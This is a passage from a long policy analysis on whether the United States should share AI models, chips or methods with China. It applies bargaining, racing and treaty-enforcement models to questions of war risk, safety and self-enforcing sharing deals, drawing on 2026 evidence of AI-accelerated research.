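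An equal split of compute would require constant adjustment and a reversal of America's restrictions on advanced chips. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, think the United States is unlikely to beat China at expanding energy infrastructure, and that China, if determined, could build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster. A deal that supplied China with chips would remove the main constraint on its computing power.

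Even if two countries had identical models and equal compute, the one with more factories could build more drones and ships from the same designs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could also agree to keep their armed forces at roughly their current size. That might work if AI can bring a military advantage only through visible hardware. But it wouldn't limit gains in cyber operations, strategy or persuasion, which may not need any new hardware.

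This matters for proposals to share AI because the American lead in AI may now be offsetting China's lead in manufacturing. If so, AI parity could push the overall balance past 0.5 in China's favour, and perhaps past 0.57, the point at which the United States would become the state with a reason to attack. Nobody knows the present balance, so the right amount of sharing is also unknown.

### What if one side leaves?

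Goldstein and Salib don't discuss how a joint laboratory would end. Both countries would keep the models they already had, and their researchers would take home what they had learned. If the main training cluster were in the United States, China would leave with a model that soon went out of date, while the United States would keep the means to build the next one. Beijing would expect this and presumably insist on its own cluster. But with two equal clusters, neither country would need the other much.

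A partner would be most tempted to leave when a small lead could grow into a large one, which is also when its leaving would most alarm the other side. Goldstein and Salib say such a contest has momentum, meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. If AI systems began to improve their successors rapidly, a government might decide that a few weeks' head start was worth more than the partnership.

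Still, a joint laboratory might do some good even if it eventually failed. Chadefaux observes that the High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community couldn't physically force a member to comply, but its monitoring would have given early warning if one began to cheat. A joint laboratory would similarly give each side some idea of the other's talent and methods, and if staff left without explanation, that would be a strong warning sign.

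Brundage and Werner give another reason not to count on a permanent American lead. China has plenty of skilled engineers, and export controls only delay it in getting enough compute. A tenfold increase in compute also improves performance by much less than tenfold. On this view, there will probably be several AI powers whether or not anyone shares. The United States would then give up less by sharing than it seems, but sharing would also do less to prevent war, since a country that is behind would expect to catch up anyway.

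### Does a balance of power keep the peace?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that war becomes less likely if power stays roughly equal. Scholars of international relations have disagreed about this for decades.

One school holds that equal states restrain each other. The other holds that war is less likely when one state is much stronger, because the strong state can get what it wants without fighting and the weak one would be foolish to resist. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) explains why neither argument is complete. As a state becomes weaker, it is more likely to accept any particular demand, but its rival also demands more, so the risk of war could rise or fall.

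The statistical studies that Powell reviews reach conflicting conclusions about whether equal power makes war less likely. Siverson and Tennefoss found that it does, while Kim and Moul found the opposite. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found equality safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth. Others found no significant relationship, and Mansfield found that war was least likely when power was either very equal or very unequal.

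Later research hasn't settled the dispute, according to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025). Lemke found that parity, together with dissatisfaction with the existing order, is associated with war in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, though more strongly in some regions than in others. Hegre's *Gravitating toward War* argues that most studies don't properly account for the size of countries, and that large, powerful countries have more ability and more reason to fight. It would be unwise to recommend or reject AI sharing based on these correlations.

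In Powell's model, the risk of war depends on the mismatch between a state's power and its current share of the benefits, not just on the balance of power. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war but would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of what is at stake by fighting. War is then worth 40 per cent of the stakes to it. The state has no reason to fight if it already has 45 per cent of the benefits, but it does if it has 30 per cent. Equal power therefore keeps the peace only if the two sides also share the benefits about equally.

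Sharing that preserves today's balance of power should help to keep the peace if both sides accept the existing division of benefits. If sharing instead makes the laggard stronger than it is today, the laggard may ask for more, for example over Taiwan. Even then, the two sides in Powell's model always reach a deal if they know each other's willingness to fight. When they don't know this, war generally becomes more likely as the mismatch between power and benefits grows.

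With AI, rival states may not agree on who is stronger. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and that current ways of measuring it are imprecise, so each side might think it would win a war. A joint laboratory would help because both governments would be testing the same model, but each would still have to guess what the other had built around it.

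### Would a close race be a reckless one?

Two countries at parity might be less likely to fight but more likely to cause an AI disaster. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this trade-off.

In the model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a given research capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Each unit of safety lowers a state's performance in the race by one unit. The winner uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. If there is a disaster, both states get 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus enmity, which measures how much a state minds its rival winning.

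A state's chance of winning depends on its performance lead and on how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives it a 65 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 6, but only 55 per cent when decisiveness is 2.

If each state knows the other's capability and the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5. If the gap shrinks to 0.09, the safety level falls to 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A state that is far ahead can be careful and still win, but it has less room for caution when a rival is close behind. The numbers have no real-world units.

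This conflicts with Goldstein and Salib's claim, in their essay on DeepSeek, that countries should race less when they are close. They compare the competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Someone with a 9.5-mile head start should run, but two people at the starting line should agree to call it off. They add that in a race with momentum, a little extra effort helps least when the runners are level.

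The disagreement is largely about whether the race ends with one winner. Goldstein and Salib's point about momentum assumes that bigger leads bring bigger rewards, so a tiny lead is worth little. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume a single prize, and small differences matter most when the race is close. At a decisiveness of 6, an extra 0.1 of performance adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of winning if the two sides are level, but less than half a point if one is already 0.8 ahead. A race to a decisive strategic advantage looks more like the single-prize race. If the rivals can't agree to cancel it, even Goldstein and Salib say they should race as hard as they can.

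In the model, openness can raise or lower risk. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and decisiveness above about 6, states that knew each other's capabilities took more risk than states that knew only their own. When decisiveness was below that level, they took less risk, because states that discovered a wide gap in capabilities competed less hard.

The historical examples fit this pattern loosely. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw that it was narrowly behind in space and hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. In the missile race of the same period, the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented that race. These examples were chosen to match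 the theory, and they show states speeding up more clearly than they show anyone neglecting safety.

Decisiveness is likely to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans knew much better what a bomb required, and they raced to build one. Parity in AI may likewise become more dangerous as governments grow surer of what further investment will achieve.

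Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same logic in 2024 to argue for keeping a lead. He wrote that with a healthy lead, the United States could use some of the extra time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China won't start a preventive war in the meantime, and that the American government will choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the current administration would.

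A lead that lets the leader be careful may also give the laggard a reason to attack. Sharing can ease this tension, depending on what the leader shares. Chips and research findings bring the laggard closer while leaving the prize as large as before, so sharing them could produce the reckless finish that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. If the winner instead reliably hands over its finished model, the loser is much less badly off, which in their analysis means lower enmity and more safety. They also see room for technology-sharing agreements to stop weak laggards from racing, an idea that Stafford and Trager have modelled.

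For the same reason, a joint laboratory would be safer than two national ones of equal strength, as long as both governments believed it was the only serious contender. If each suspected the other of running a secret project, they would be back in a close race, both starting from the same excellent model.

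## When does a concession hand over leverage that cannot be taken back?

A lagging state that receives AI becomes stronger, and it can use that strength to ask for more AI or other concessions. The standard warning is Munich in 1938, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and soon faced further demands. If each concession makes the next refusal more dangerous, a leading state that shares its AI to avoid war may be unable to stop sharing it.

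A state that foresaw a long series of demands might instead fight over the first one, or resist so stubbornly that its rival stopped asking. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) analyzes what rational states would do when the thing they are dividing affects their future strength. The outcome depends mostly on how much each concession changes the odds in a war.

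### Bargaining over something that makes its owner stronger

In Fearon's model, two states divide a territory in every period. The territory is valuable in itself and also makes its owner stronger. One state, the demanding state, holds a share x and would win a war with probability p(x). For AI, the demanding state is the laggard and the other state is the leader.

Each period, the demanding state announces a new division of land, and the other state either accepts it or goes to war. The demand works like a land grab. If the other state fights back at once, it faces the old odds, because the demanding state hasn't yet had time to turn the new land into military strength. If it accepts, it will face a stronger opponent in the next period.

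War and the discount factor δ work as in the earlier worked example. Fighting costs the other state c2. If the demanding state holds x and now asks for y, the other state compares two values:

- fighting now: (1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c2
- accepting: (1 − y) + δ[(1 − p(y))/(1 − δ) − c2]

A state that accepts the demand gets 1 − y for one period. After that, it can expect only what it would get by fighting with worse odds, because the demanding state will always demand everything above that amount.

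Fearon proves that the two states never fight if p(x) is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in territory has an arbitrarily small effect on the odds. If a demand is so large that the other state would rather fight, the demanding state can shrink it. A smaller demand does less future damage, and at some size the other state does as well by accepting as by fighting. Sometimes that size is below zero, and the demanding state has to give up land itself. It still prefers this to war, because both sides would lose something by fighting. The proof also assumes that the states can divide the territory as finely as they like and that neither enjoys gambling.

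Peace here means only that nobody fights. A state can still lose everything it has, one small slice at a time.

### How far do the demands go?

Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, so that p(x) = x. With δ = 0.9 and c2 = 1, the demanding state gains c2(1 − δ)² = 0.01 each period. At an even split, fighting is worth 4 to the other state. If it gives up 0.01 instead, it gets 0.49 now, and the option of fighting next period is worth 0.9 × 3.9 = 3.51 today, for the same total of 4. The demanding state can repeat this each period, and after about 50 periods the other state has no territory left.

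Losing power does make the other state resist more. If territory had no effect on the odds, the demanding state could take 0.1 at once but would then have to stop. When territory does affect the odds, the demanding state can take only 0.01 at a time but can keep going.

The odds may also respond more or less strongly to territory than this. Fearon uses a straight line, p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx, limited to values between 0 and 1, which gives equal odds at an even split. The slope b is how many percentage points the odds change when one percentage point of territory changes hands. He calls the situation offense-dominant if b is above 1 and defense-dominant if b is below 1. These terms describe only this sensitivity, not whether striking first is an advantage.

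For values of b other than 1, there is a division at which demands stop:

x* = ½ + c2(1 − δ)/(1 − b)

| Slope b | Effect of 10 more points of territory on the odds | What happens from an even split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 points | Demands get smaller and settle at 0.7 |
| 1 | 10 points | The demanding state gains 0.01 a period and has everything after about 50 periods |
| 1.5 | 15 points | Demands get larger, and the demanding state has everything after about 30 periods |

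With b = 0.5, the other state loses power slowly as it gives up territory, while its remaining territory becomes more worth fighting for. With b = 1.5, each concession weakens it so much that it has to make a bigger one next time. The stopping point then becomes a tipping point at 0.3. A demanding state that starts above 0.3 ends with everything, while one that starts below 0.3 has to make the concessions itself and ends with only 0.1, which its rival doesn't consider worth a war.

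The size of early demands is a poor guide to which case applies. From an even split, the first demand is about 0.018 when b = 0.5 and only 0.007 when b = 1.5, because a state that stands to lose more power resists harder at first. A leader whose rival asked for very little might wrongly conclude that conceding was safe.

These examples favour the demanding state, because it makes all the offers. Fearon also considers other bargaining procedures in which either state can always choose to fight and the demands keep moving in one direction. Under defense dominance, peaceful bargaining with these procedures ends in a central zone of fairly equal divisions, unless the starting point is extreme. Under offense dominance, bargaining that starts outside the central zone ends with the weaker state nearly or completely eliminated. If war costs each state 1, the central zone in these examples runs from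 0.3 to 0.7.

Demands also go further when war is more costly for the other state. With b = 0.5, raising that cost from 1 to 2 makes demands settle at 0.9 instead of 0.7. This makes the effect of nuclear weapons hard to judge. Fearon notes that many scholars think these weapons make relations between major powers defense-dominant, which would limit how far demands can go. But they also make leaders more afraid of war, so leaders concede more before resisting.

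### The concession that causes a war

Peace can fail when a small concession sharply raises the recipient's chance of winning a war. In Fearon's example, a river separates two states. Both can defend themselves as long as each controls its own bank, but a state that gains a foothold on the far bank can quickly conquer the other. He mentions the Golan Heights as real territory that might confer this kind of advantage.

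Suppose the demanding state holds half of a territory worth 10, and war would cost each side 1. The demanding state would win with probability 0.65, because it gets more military power out of the same resources. Fighting is then worth 5.5 to it, while keeping half forever is worth only 5. It is therefore dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than accept the present division. Fighting is worth 2.5 to the other state.

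If the odds changed smoothly, the other state could delay war by conceding a sliver of land, which would be worth about 2.75 to it and better than war. But if the sliver is on the far side of the river and raises the demanding state's odds to 0.8, conceding it is worth only 1.4, and the other state fights rather than give up anything. A jump of only three points, to 0.68, would have been enough to make it fight.

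Both states would be better off with a permanent 60–40 split, worth 6 to one and 4 to the other. But the demanding state can't credibly offer this, because both know that once it was across the river, its rival would accept 10 per cent a period rather than fight.

A jump doesn't cause war by itself. If the demanding state had been content with half, the other state's refusal would not have led to war. The same is true if the states can hand over territory only in large pieces. When p(x) = x, the other state will concede at most 0.01 at a time, so if the smallest possible piece is 0.05, it refuses. Neither state is dissatisfied in that case, so the division stays as it is. War follows only if one of them would rather fight than accept that division. Model weights also come in one large piece, so a leader could safely refuse to share them only if the laggard would rather accept the present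 situation than fight.

### How is AI different from territory?

A leader that shares a model keeps its own copy. Suppose the leader has 3 units of AI capability and the laggard has 1, a 0.25 share of the total. If these were units of territory, handing one over would leave each side with 2. But if the leader copies one unit of capability to the laggard, the leader still has 3 and the laggard has 2, a 0.4 share. Even if the leader shares everything, both have 3, so copying alone can't put the laggard ahead in AI.

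That weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. In the example with b = 1.5, moving from 0.25 to 0.4 takes the laggard across the tipping point at 0.3 and reverses which state has to make concessions. In the river example, the land is worth almost nothing in itself. The other state refuses to give it up only because of its effect on the odds, so being able to keep the land as well wouldn't help that state much.

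Fearon's model also lets the demanding state take territory and leave its rival to decide whether to respond. A laggard can do something similar by stealing an AI model, but otherwise it has to ask the leader for access. If the leader makes the offers and the laggard decides whether to fight, the result is reversed, and with b = 0.5 the laggard ends with 0.3 instead of 0.7. A leader that controls access to its next AI model therefore has more bargaining power than it would in the basic version of Fearon's model.

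Land can change hands again, by treaty or by force, but copied knowledge can't be recovered. This difference favours the objection more than any other. The leading state could in theory destroy every copy of a set of weights if it knew where they all were, but it can't make foreign researchers forget a training method. Even winning a war wouldn't solve this unless the winner took control of the laboratories and the people in them.

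AI companies already withhold some of their research knowledge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would say this about ordinary trade secrets too, so the redactions don't prove that the information is decisive. But Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and withheld the detail that might help competitors act on them.

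### A shared model gets old

A lagging state can keep a model forever, but the advantage it gives may not last long. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that Google's new model scored 53 on the testing company's intelligence index. Google's previous model above its cheaper "Flash" class, released a little over seven months earlier, scored 30. A rival given the older model in the spring would have been far behind by the end of September.

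Another measure is the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of models from 2024 and 2025, found that this length was doubling about every three and a half months. At that rate, a seven-month-old model can handle tasks only a quarter as long as the newest one can. The estimate covers only coding tasks, where AI companies have concentrated their efforts, and other abilities may become outdated more slowly.

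A concession harms the leader much less if what it hands over loses value with age. Suppose a transfer lets the laggard extract an extra 0.1 from the leader in each period. With δ = 0.9, the leader loses 1 in total if the effect is permanent, but only about 0.18 if the effect halves every period. Most of the damage in Fearon's model occurs because the territory never loses its value.

Some effects of a transfer last after the model is outdated, however. If the laggard uses it to design a better missile or find weaknesses in a power grid, what it learns stays useful until the leader develops a defence. A model that is good enough for a particular military task doesn't become worse at it when a newer model appears. Most importantly, the laggard can use the model to build its own successor, and if it can do that well, the benefit of the transfer never really fades.

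### Would one transfer make the odds jump?

AI capability can rise in large steps, as the 23-point gain in one release shows. But a higher test score doesn't help armed forces win a war until they have fitted the model into their planning, weapons and training. A "period" in Fearon's model includes the time a state needs to turn new resources into military strength. If this takes the laggard's forces several years, the leader has time to see what is happening, adapt and bargain again. The same transfer is much more dangerous if it brings a decisive gain within weeks.

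A concession is most likely to hand over leverage that cannot be taken back if it helps a rival use AI to speed up AI research. A small lead in AI might then grow by itself, and a transfer that let the laggard start the same process would raise its rate of progress as well as its current level. In *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a July 2025 expert workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues described some observers who expected automated research to accelerate AI rapidly and others who saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

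METR's assessment supports the view that something unusual is happening, at least at Anthropic. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, staff and compute. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent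 of the current acceleration to AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Google reached a different conclusion about its own work. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, seemed to give AI more credit. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

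These statements could be consistent. AI can do a lot of the work without speeding up the whole process much if researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. The two companies may also differ, and Google's practice may have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview. But a government deciding what to share would have to plan for anything from no acceleration to a doubling.

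### What a transfer would do to the laggard's research

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers. A model's capability depends on training compute and algorithms. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast.

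Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a formula in which algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of research labour times experimental compute. With the same compute, two to three times as much progress would therefore require four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

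The same formula gives a rough idea of how much a shared model could help a laggard. Suppose the leader and the laggard have equally good researchers, but the laggard has only a quarter as much compute for experiments. If only the leader has AI that multiplies labour by ten, the laggard's algorithms improve at about a sixth of the leader's pace. If the leader shares that AI, they improve at half the leader's pace, which is much faster but still leaves the laggard falling further behind.

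The real effect would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers already have good models that help with their research, and running many copies of the shared model would take chips away from experiments. But a laggard that received plenty of chips along with the model could match the leader's pace, so sharing both would matter much more than sharing the model alone.

A laggard might also lack the methods that make the model useful for research, such as ways to organise AI agents, check their results and choose experiments. These methods may matter as much as the weights. Some of the material that Anthropic removed from the assessment may describe such methods, which, unlike a model, could help with every later generation.

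### Do small leads grow?

The leading AI companies haven't clearly pulled away from the rest, as they would if the company with the best AI also improved fastest. Google had released no model above its Flash class for more than seven months, then matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index with a single release, Gemini 4 Argon, in September. It caught up during the same autumn that METR was measuring a rapid speed-up at Anthropic.

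The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Google has many chips and researchers. A company with fewer chips might not recover from a seven-month gap so easily. Public models also don't show the whole lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one step up, at Anthropic's Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Newer internal models helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

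Even if every developer sped up equally, the time gaps between them would matter more. When progress is twice as fast, a seven-month lag means as large a difference in capability as a 14-month lag did before. A leader might therefore gain power without lengthening its lead in time, and what it could give away would also become more valuable.

Further acceleration isn't certain. Cotra calculates that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her formula also includes two limits on progress, because experiments need compute and new ideas become harder to find. Progress could still be very fast, but it could also level off after one or two doublings.

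It may be hard to tell in advance which transfer would cause a jump. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. A government can't easily promise to share everything below a threshold if a developer and an evaluator with access to the developer's private data can be unsure whether a model has crossed it.

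### When the objection holds

The objection is strongest when the laggard can turn a transfer into a large gain before the leader can respond, and can keep that gain without help. Methods for automating AI research are the clearest candidate, especially if the laggard has enough chips to use them. Such methods don't go out of date as a model does, and the leader can't take them back. The danger is greatest if the laggard already has demands that it would rather fight over than drop.

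If the laggard receives a finished model but lacks the chips or know-how to build the next one, the leader's loss of leverage is mostly temporary. The loss is small if the laggard would soon have caught up anyway.

A working nuclear deterrent weakens the objection further, though it would do less to protect a leader that shares AI if the dispute were over trade or marginal territory.

On the evidence from late 2026, giving China the weights of one current model would probably not sharply raise the odds of a major war, because the model's value would fall within months and Chinese developers would still be short of compute. Sharing the methods and the chips as well would be riskier. The case for caution would be stronger if other companies found the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic.

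But a transfer whose value fades also stops reassuring the laggard. A transfer that brings the laggard close to parity in January may leave it as frightened as before by autumn, when the leader has a much better model. To keep the peace this way, the leader would have to keep sharing, and it could refuse each time it developed a new model.

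## Can a sharing deal enforce itself?

A laggard will rely on shared AI only if it has reason to expect the sharing to continue. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a deal could last without an outside authority to enforce it, because each side would lose by breaking it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

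They find that such a deal can work if the leader hands over its knowledge in instalments while the laggard stops trying to win. But if winning matters a lot, the deal may hold only when the laggard is neither too close nor too far behind.

### The race and the deal

In the model, two states build up a stock of AI discoveries. Each period has three steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1. Research may produce one discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states.
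2. Both states learn what has been discovered, whether anything has gone wrong, and whether either of them has reached transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the whole strategic situation. If one has, the race is over.
3. Otherwise, the state that is ahead decides how many of its extra discoveries to share.

Each discovery brings a benefit in every later period, which the two states split if both have the discovery and one state keeps if it alone has it. The first state to reach transformative AI gets a further benefit in every period from then on, and the other bears a loss in each of those periods. Nobody knows beforehand how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

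Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share transformative AI itself. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the laggard does any research, both go back to racing and never cooperate again, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger.

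The leader is then certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer failures, because only the leader tries out new technology and it shares only what it has already tested.

Sharing in instalments gives both sides something to lose. The laggard would miss out on future discoveries if it broke the deal. The leader would face a rival no further behind than at the start. If the leader handed over everything at once, the laggard could then start a race on level terms.

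### A worked case

Stafford and Trager illustrate the deal with these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| δ | Value today of a benefit of 1 that arrives next period | 0.95 |
| ν | Chance that a period of research produces a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a new discovery by the state in front is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| λφ | Each state's expected loss per period from failures that one researching state causes (λ is the loss from a failure and φ its probability) | 0.25 |
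| α | Total benefit per period from each discovery | 0.9 |
| τ | Winner's benefit per period from transformative AI | 1 |
| κ | Loser's loss per period | 4 |

With these values, both states keep to the deal only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard breaks the deal if it is one behind, and the leader breaks it if the gap is three or more.

In the model's solution, the options in these decisions have similar payoffs. The table gives each state's expected payoff relative to a world in which all research stops today and both states keep their existing benefits. The leader's figures apply just after it has made an ordinary discovery and must decide whether to share.

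| Gap in discoveries | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 | The laggard breaks the deal |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 | The deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 | The leader breaks the deal |

The deal lasts 25 periods on average before the leader reaches transformative AI. Over that time the laggard gains about 35 from shared discoveries, but loses about 34.5 from the leader's eventual victory and about 3 from the leader's failures. So it ends up slightly worse off than if all research had stopped, and accepts the deal only because racing from two discoveries behind would be worse.

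The leader also gains little by sharing. At a gap of two, it gains less than 2 per cent over withholding, so a small mistake about the size of the gap or the value of a discovery would be enough to change its decision.

### When does the gap have to be in the middle?

In the model, a race can be easier to avoid when one side is far ahead. This happens if ordinary discoveries are worth little, because a distant laggard then gives up research on its own. It can also happen when failures do a lot of harm, since the leader may keep sharing just to stop its rival from causing accidents. In the worked case, if the expected loss from failures were above 0.45 instead of 0.25, the leader would share however far ahead it was.

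If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a laggard too far behind to win would keep researching to get them, a sharing deal can enforce itself only when the gap between leader and laggard is moderate. In that case, a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share, because it will probably win the race anyway, while a laggard that is very close might win and so has little reason to stop racing.

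Stafford and Trager give four conditions that together are enough to produce this middle range, based partly on proofs and partly on numerical calculations:

- research produces discoveries often enough;
- the benefit of each discovery is neither too low nor too high;
- any one discovery is unlikely to be transformative AI;
- the difference between winning and losing is large.

The last condition matters because the deal fails at every gap if κ falls from 4 to 1 for both states. This is surprising, since higher stakes might be expected to make cooperation harder. The laggard would accept the deal even when only one discovery behind, where the deal is worth 23.5 to it and racing is worth 21.0. But the leader would now get 45.0 by withholding and 43.9 by sharing, because losing the race would no longer be bad enough to make sharing worthwhile.

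If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, no gap will make a sharing deal enforce itself. This is a problem for AI because a new model can earn a lot of money long before anyone reaches transformative AI.

It is also hard to say what a gap of two discoveries would mean for the United States and China. Stafford and Trager set aside how to measure the gap, but suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A rule based on dates would be easy to write down, but neither government could use it to work out whether a seven-month lag is inside the range where the deal holds.

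### Why not just pay the laggard?

Instead of sharing technology, the leader could pay the laggard not to do research, which looks safer. Stafford and Trager find that this sometimes works, including in some cases where sharing fails. It can also break down because the leader keeps making discoveries that the laggard doesn't get.

As the gap grows, a race threatens the leader less, so the leader is willing to share less. If the laggard would eventually be too far behind to bother racing, the leader could then stop sharing altogether. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing shortly before the sharing ended. The leader can foresee that too, and would stop sharing earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first time the leader is due to share, so the deal never starts.

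A single large payment doesn't help either, because the laggard could take the money and race. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the gap between them constant. The laggard can always threaten to race, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing. When discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably still far away, sharing works even though payments fail.

Remote access to the leader's models would probably work more like a payment. The laggard could benefit for as long as the service continued, but it would learn less about building its own models, so its threat to race would weaken.

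Sharing knowledge about AI might not be enough to preserve the threat. In the model, both states have the same chance of making a discovery if they do research. A separate RAND model of AGI competition also includes the gaps between two countries in hardware, AI adoption and, in some versions, capital. A laggard short of chips could keep falling behind even with shared knowledge, so a deal might have to include chips too.

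### What if one side cheats?

The analysis so far assumes that each state can see whether the other is keeping its word. Stafford and Trager also analyse what happens when the laggard can do research in secret. The laggard still receives the leader's discoveries, so it can only gain ground. But it can't make much use of its own secret discoveries without revealing the research, and a failure would reveal it too.

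Under some assumptions, the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. Under others, the laggard stays honest even though nobody is checking. This can happen if transformative AI is far off, or if failures are likely or damaging. The laggard will receive the leader's ordinary discoveries anyway, so secret research mainly gives it a chance of winning, which may not be worth pursuing.

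In a second version, the leader can hide its discoveries. The laggard can't tell when the leader owes it one, so the leader shares one discovery on a fixed schedule instead. The deal can still work, but bad luck may end it. With the earlier value of ν, a leader that shares every third period expects to make 1.2 discoveries between one scheduled share and the next, but about 22 per cent of the time it makes none. If this happens often enough, the laggard catches up and the leader has nothing left to share, which the laggard can't distinguish from cheating.

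In each version, only one side is unable to see what the other is doing. The results show that perfect monitoring isn't necessary, but they don't show that a deal could survive both governments cheating at the same time. Real governments have also hidden large programmes. North Korea built a complete nuclear arsenal through a secret programme, according to an Old Dominion University brief on nuclear safeguards.

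In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring a related agreement would need. Both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and each pays for inspections. If one catches the other secretly moving ahead, it restarts the race. In the paper's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of getting caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because it lowers the average payoff from cheating to 2.5.

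However, inspectors would have less time to catch cheating as a pause went on. In Gan's main example, the trailing country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so after two years the trailing country could catch up in under six months, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. Detecting cheating faster would cost more, and after about 19 months the agreement would no longer be worth its cost. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

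Closer rivals have even less time. If the country behind had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is another reason nearly level rivals may struggle to make a deal. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts.

Gan also shows that a threat to resume racing may not be believable. In one scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race. Restarting would be worth the risk only after about six months of safety research. The grim trigger in the sharing deal has a related weakness. When the states are two discoveries apart, both would be better off returning to the deal after a breach than racing for good. If each expects the other to forgive a breach, the threat of punishment deters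 much less.

### Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty an example?

Stafford and Trager think a bargain like this has worked once before. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of countries with nuclear weapons could rise sharply within a decade. Today nine countries have them, although about 40 could build them. Stafford and Trager partly credit the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which most countries promised not to acquire the bomb and received help with civilian nuclear technology.

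By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries that didn't have it, but their original plan didn't include the help. Many other governments objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. Some of these objections mattered because a 1958 American intelligence estimate had judged several of the countries capable of developing nuclear weapons within ten years.

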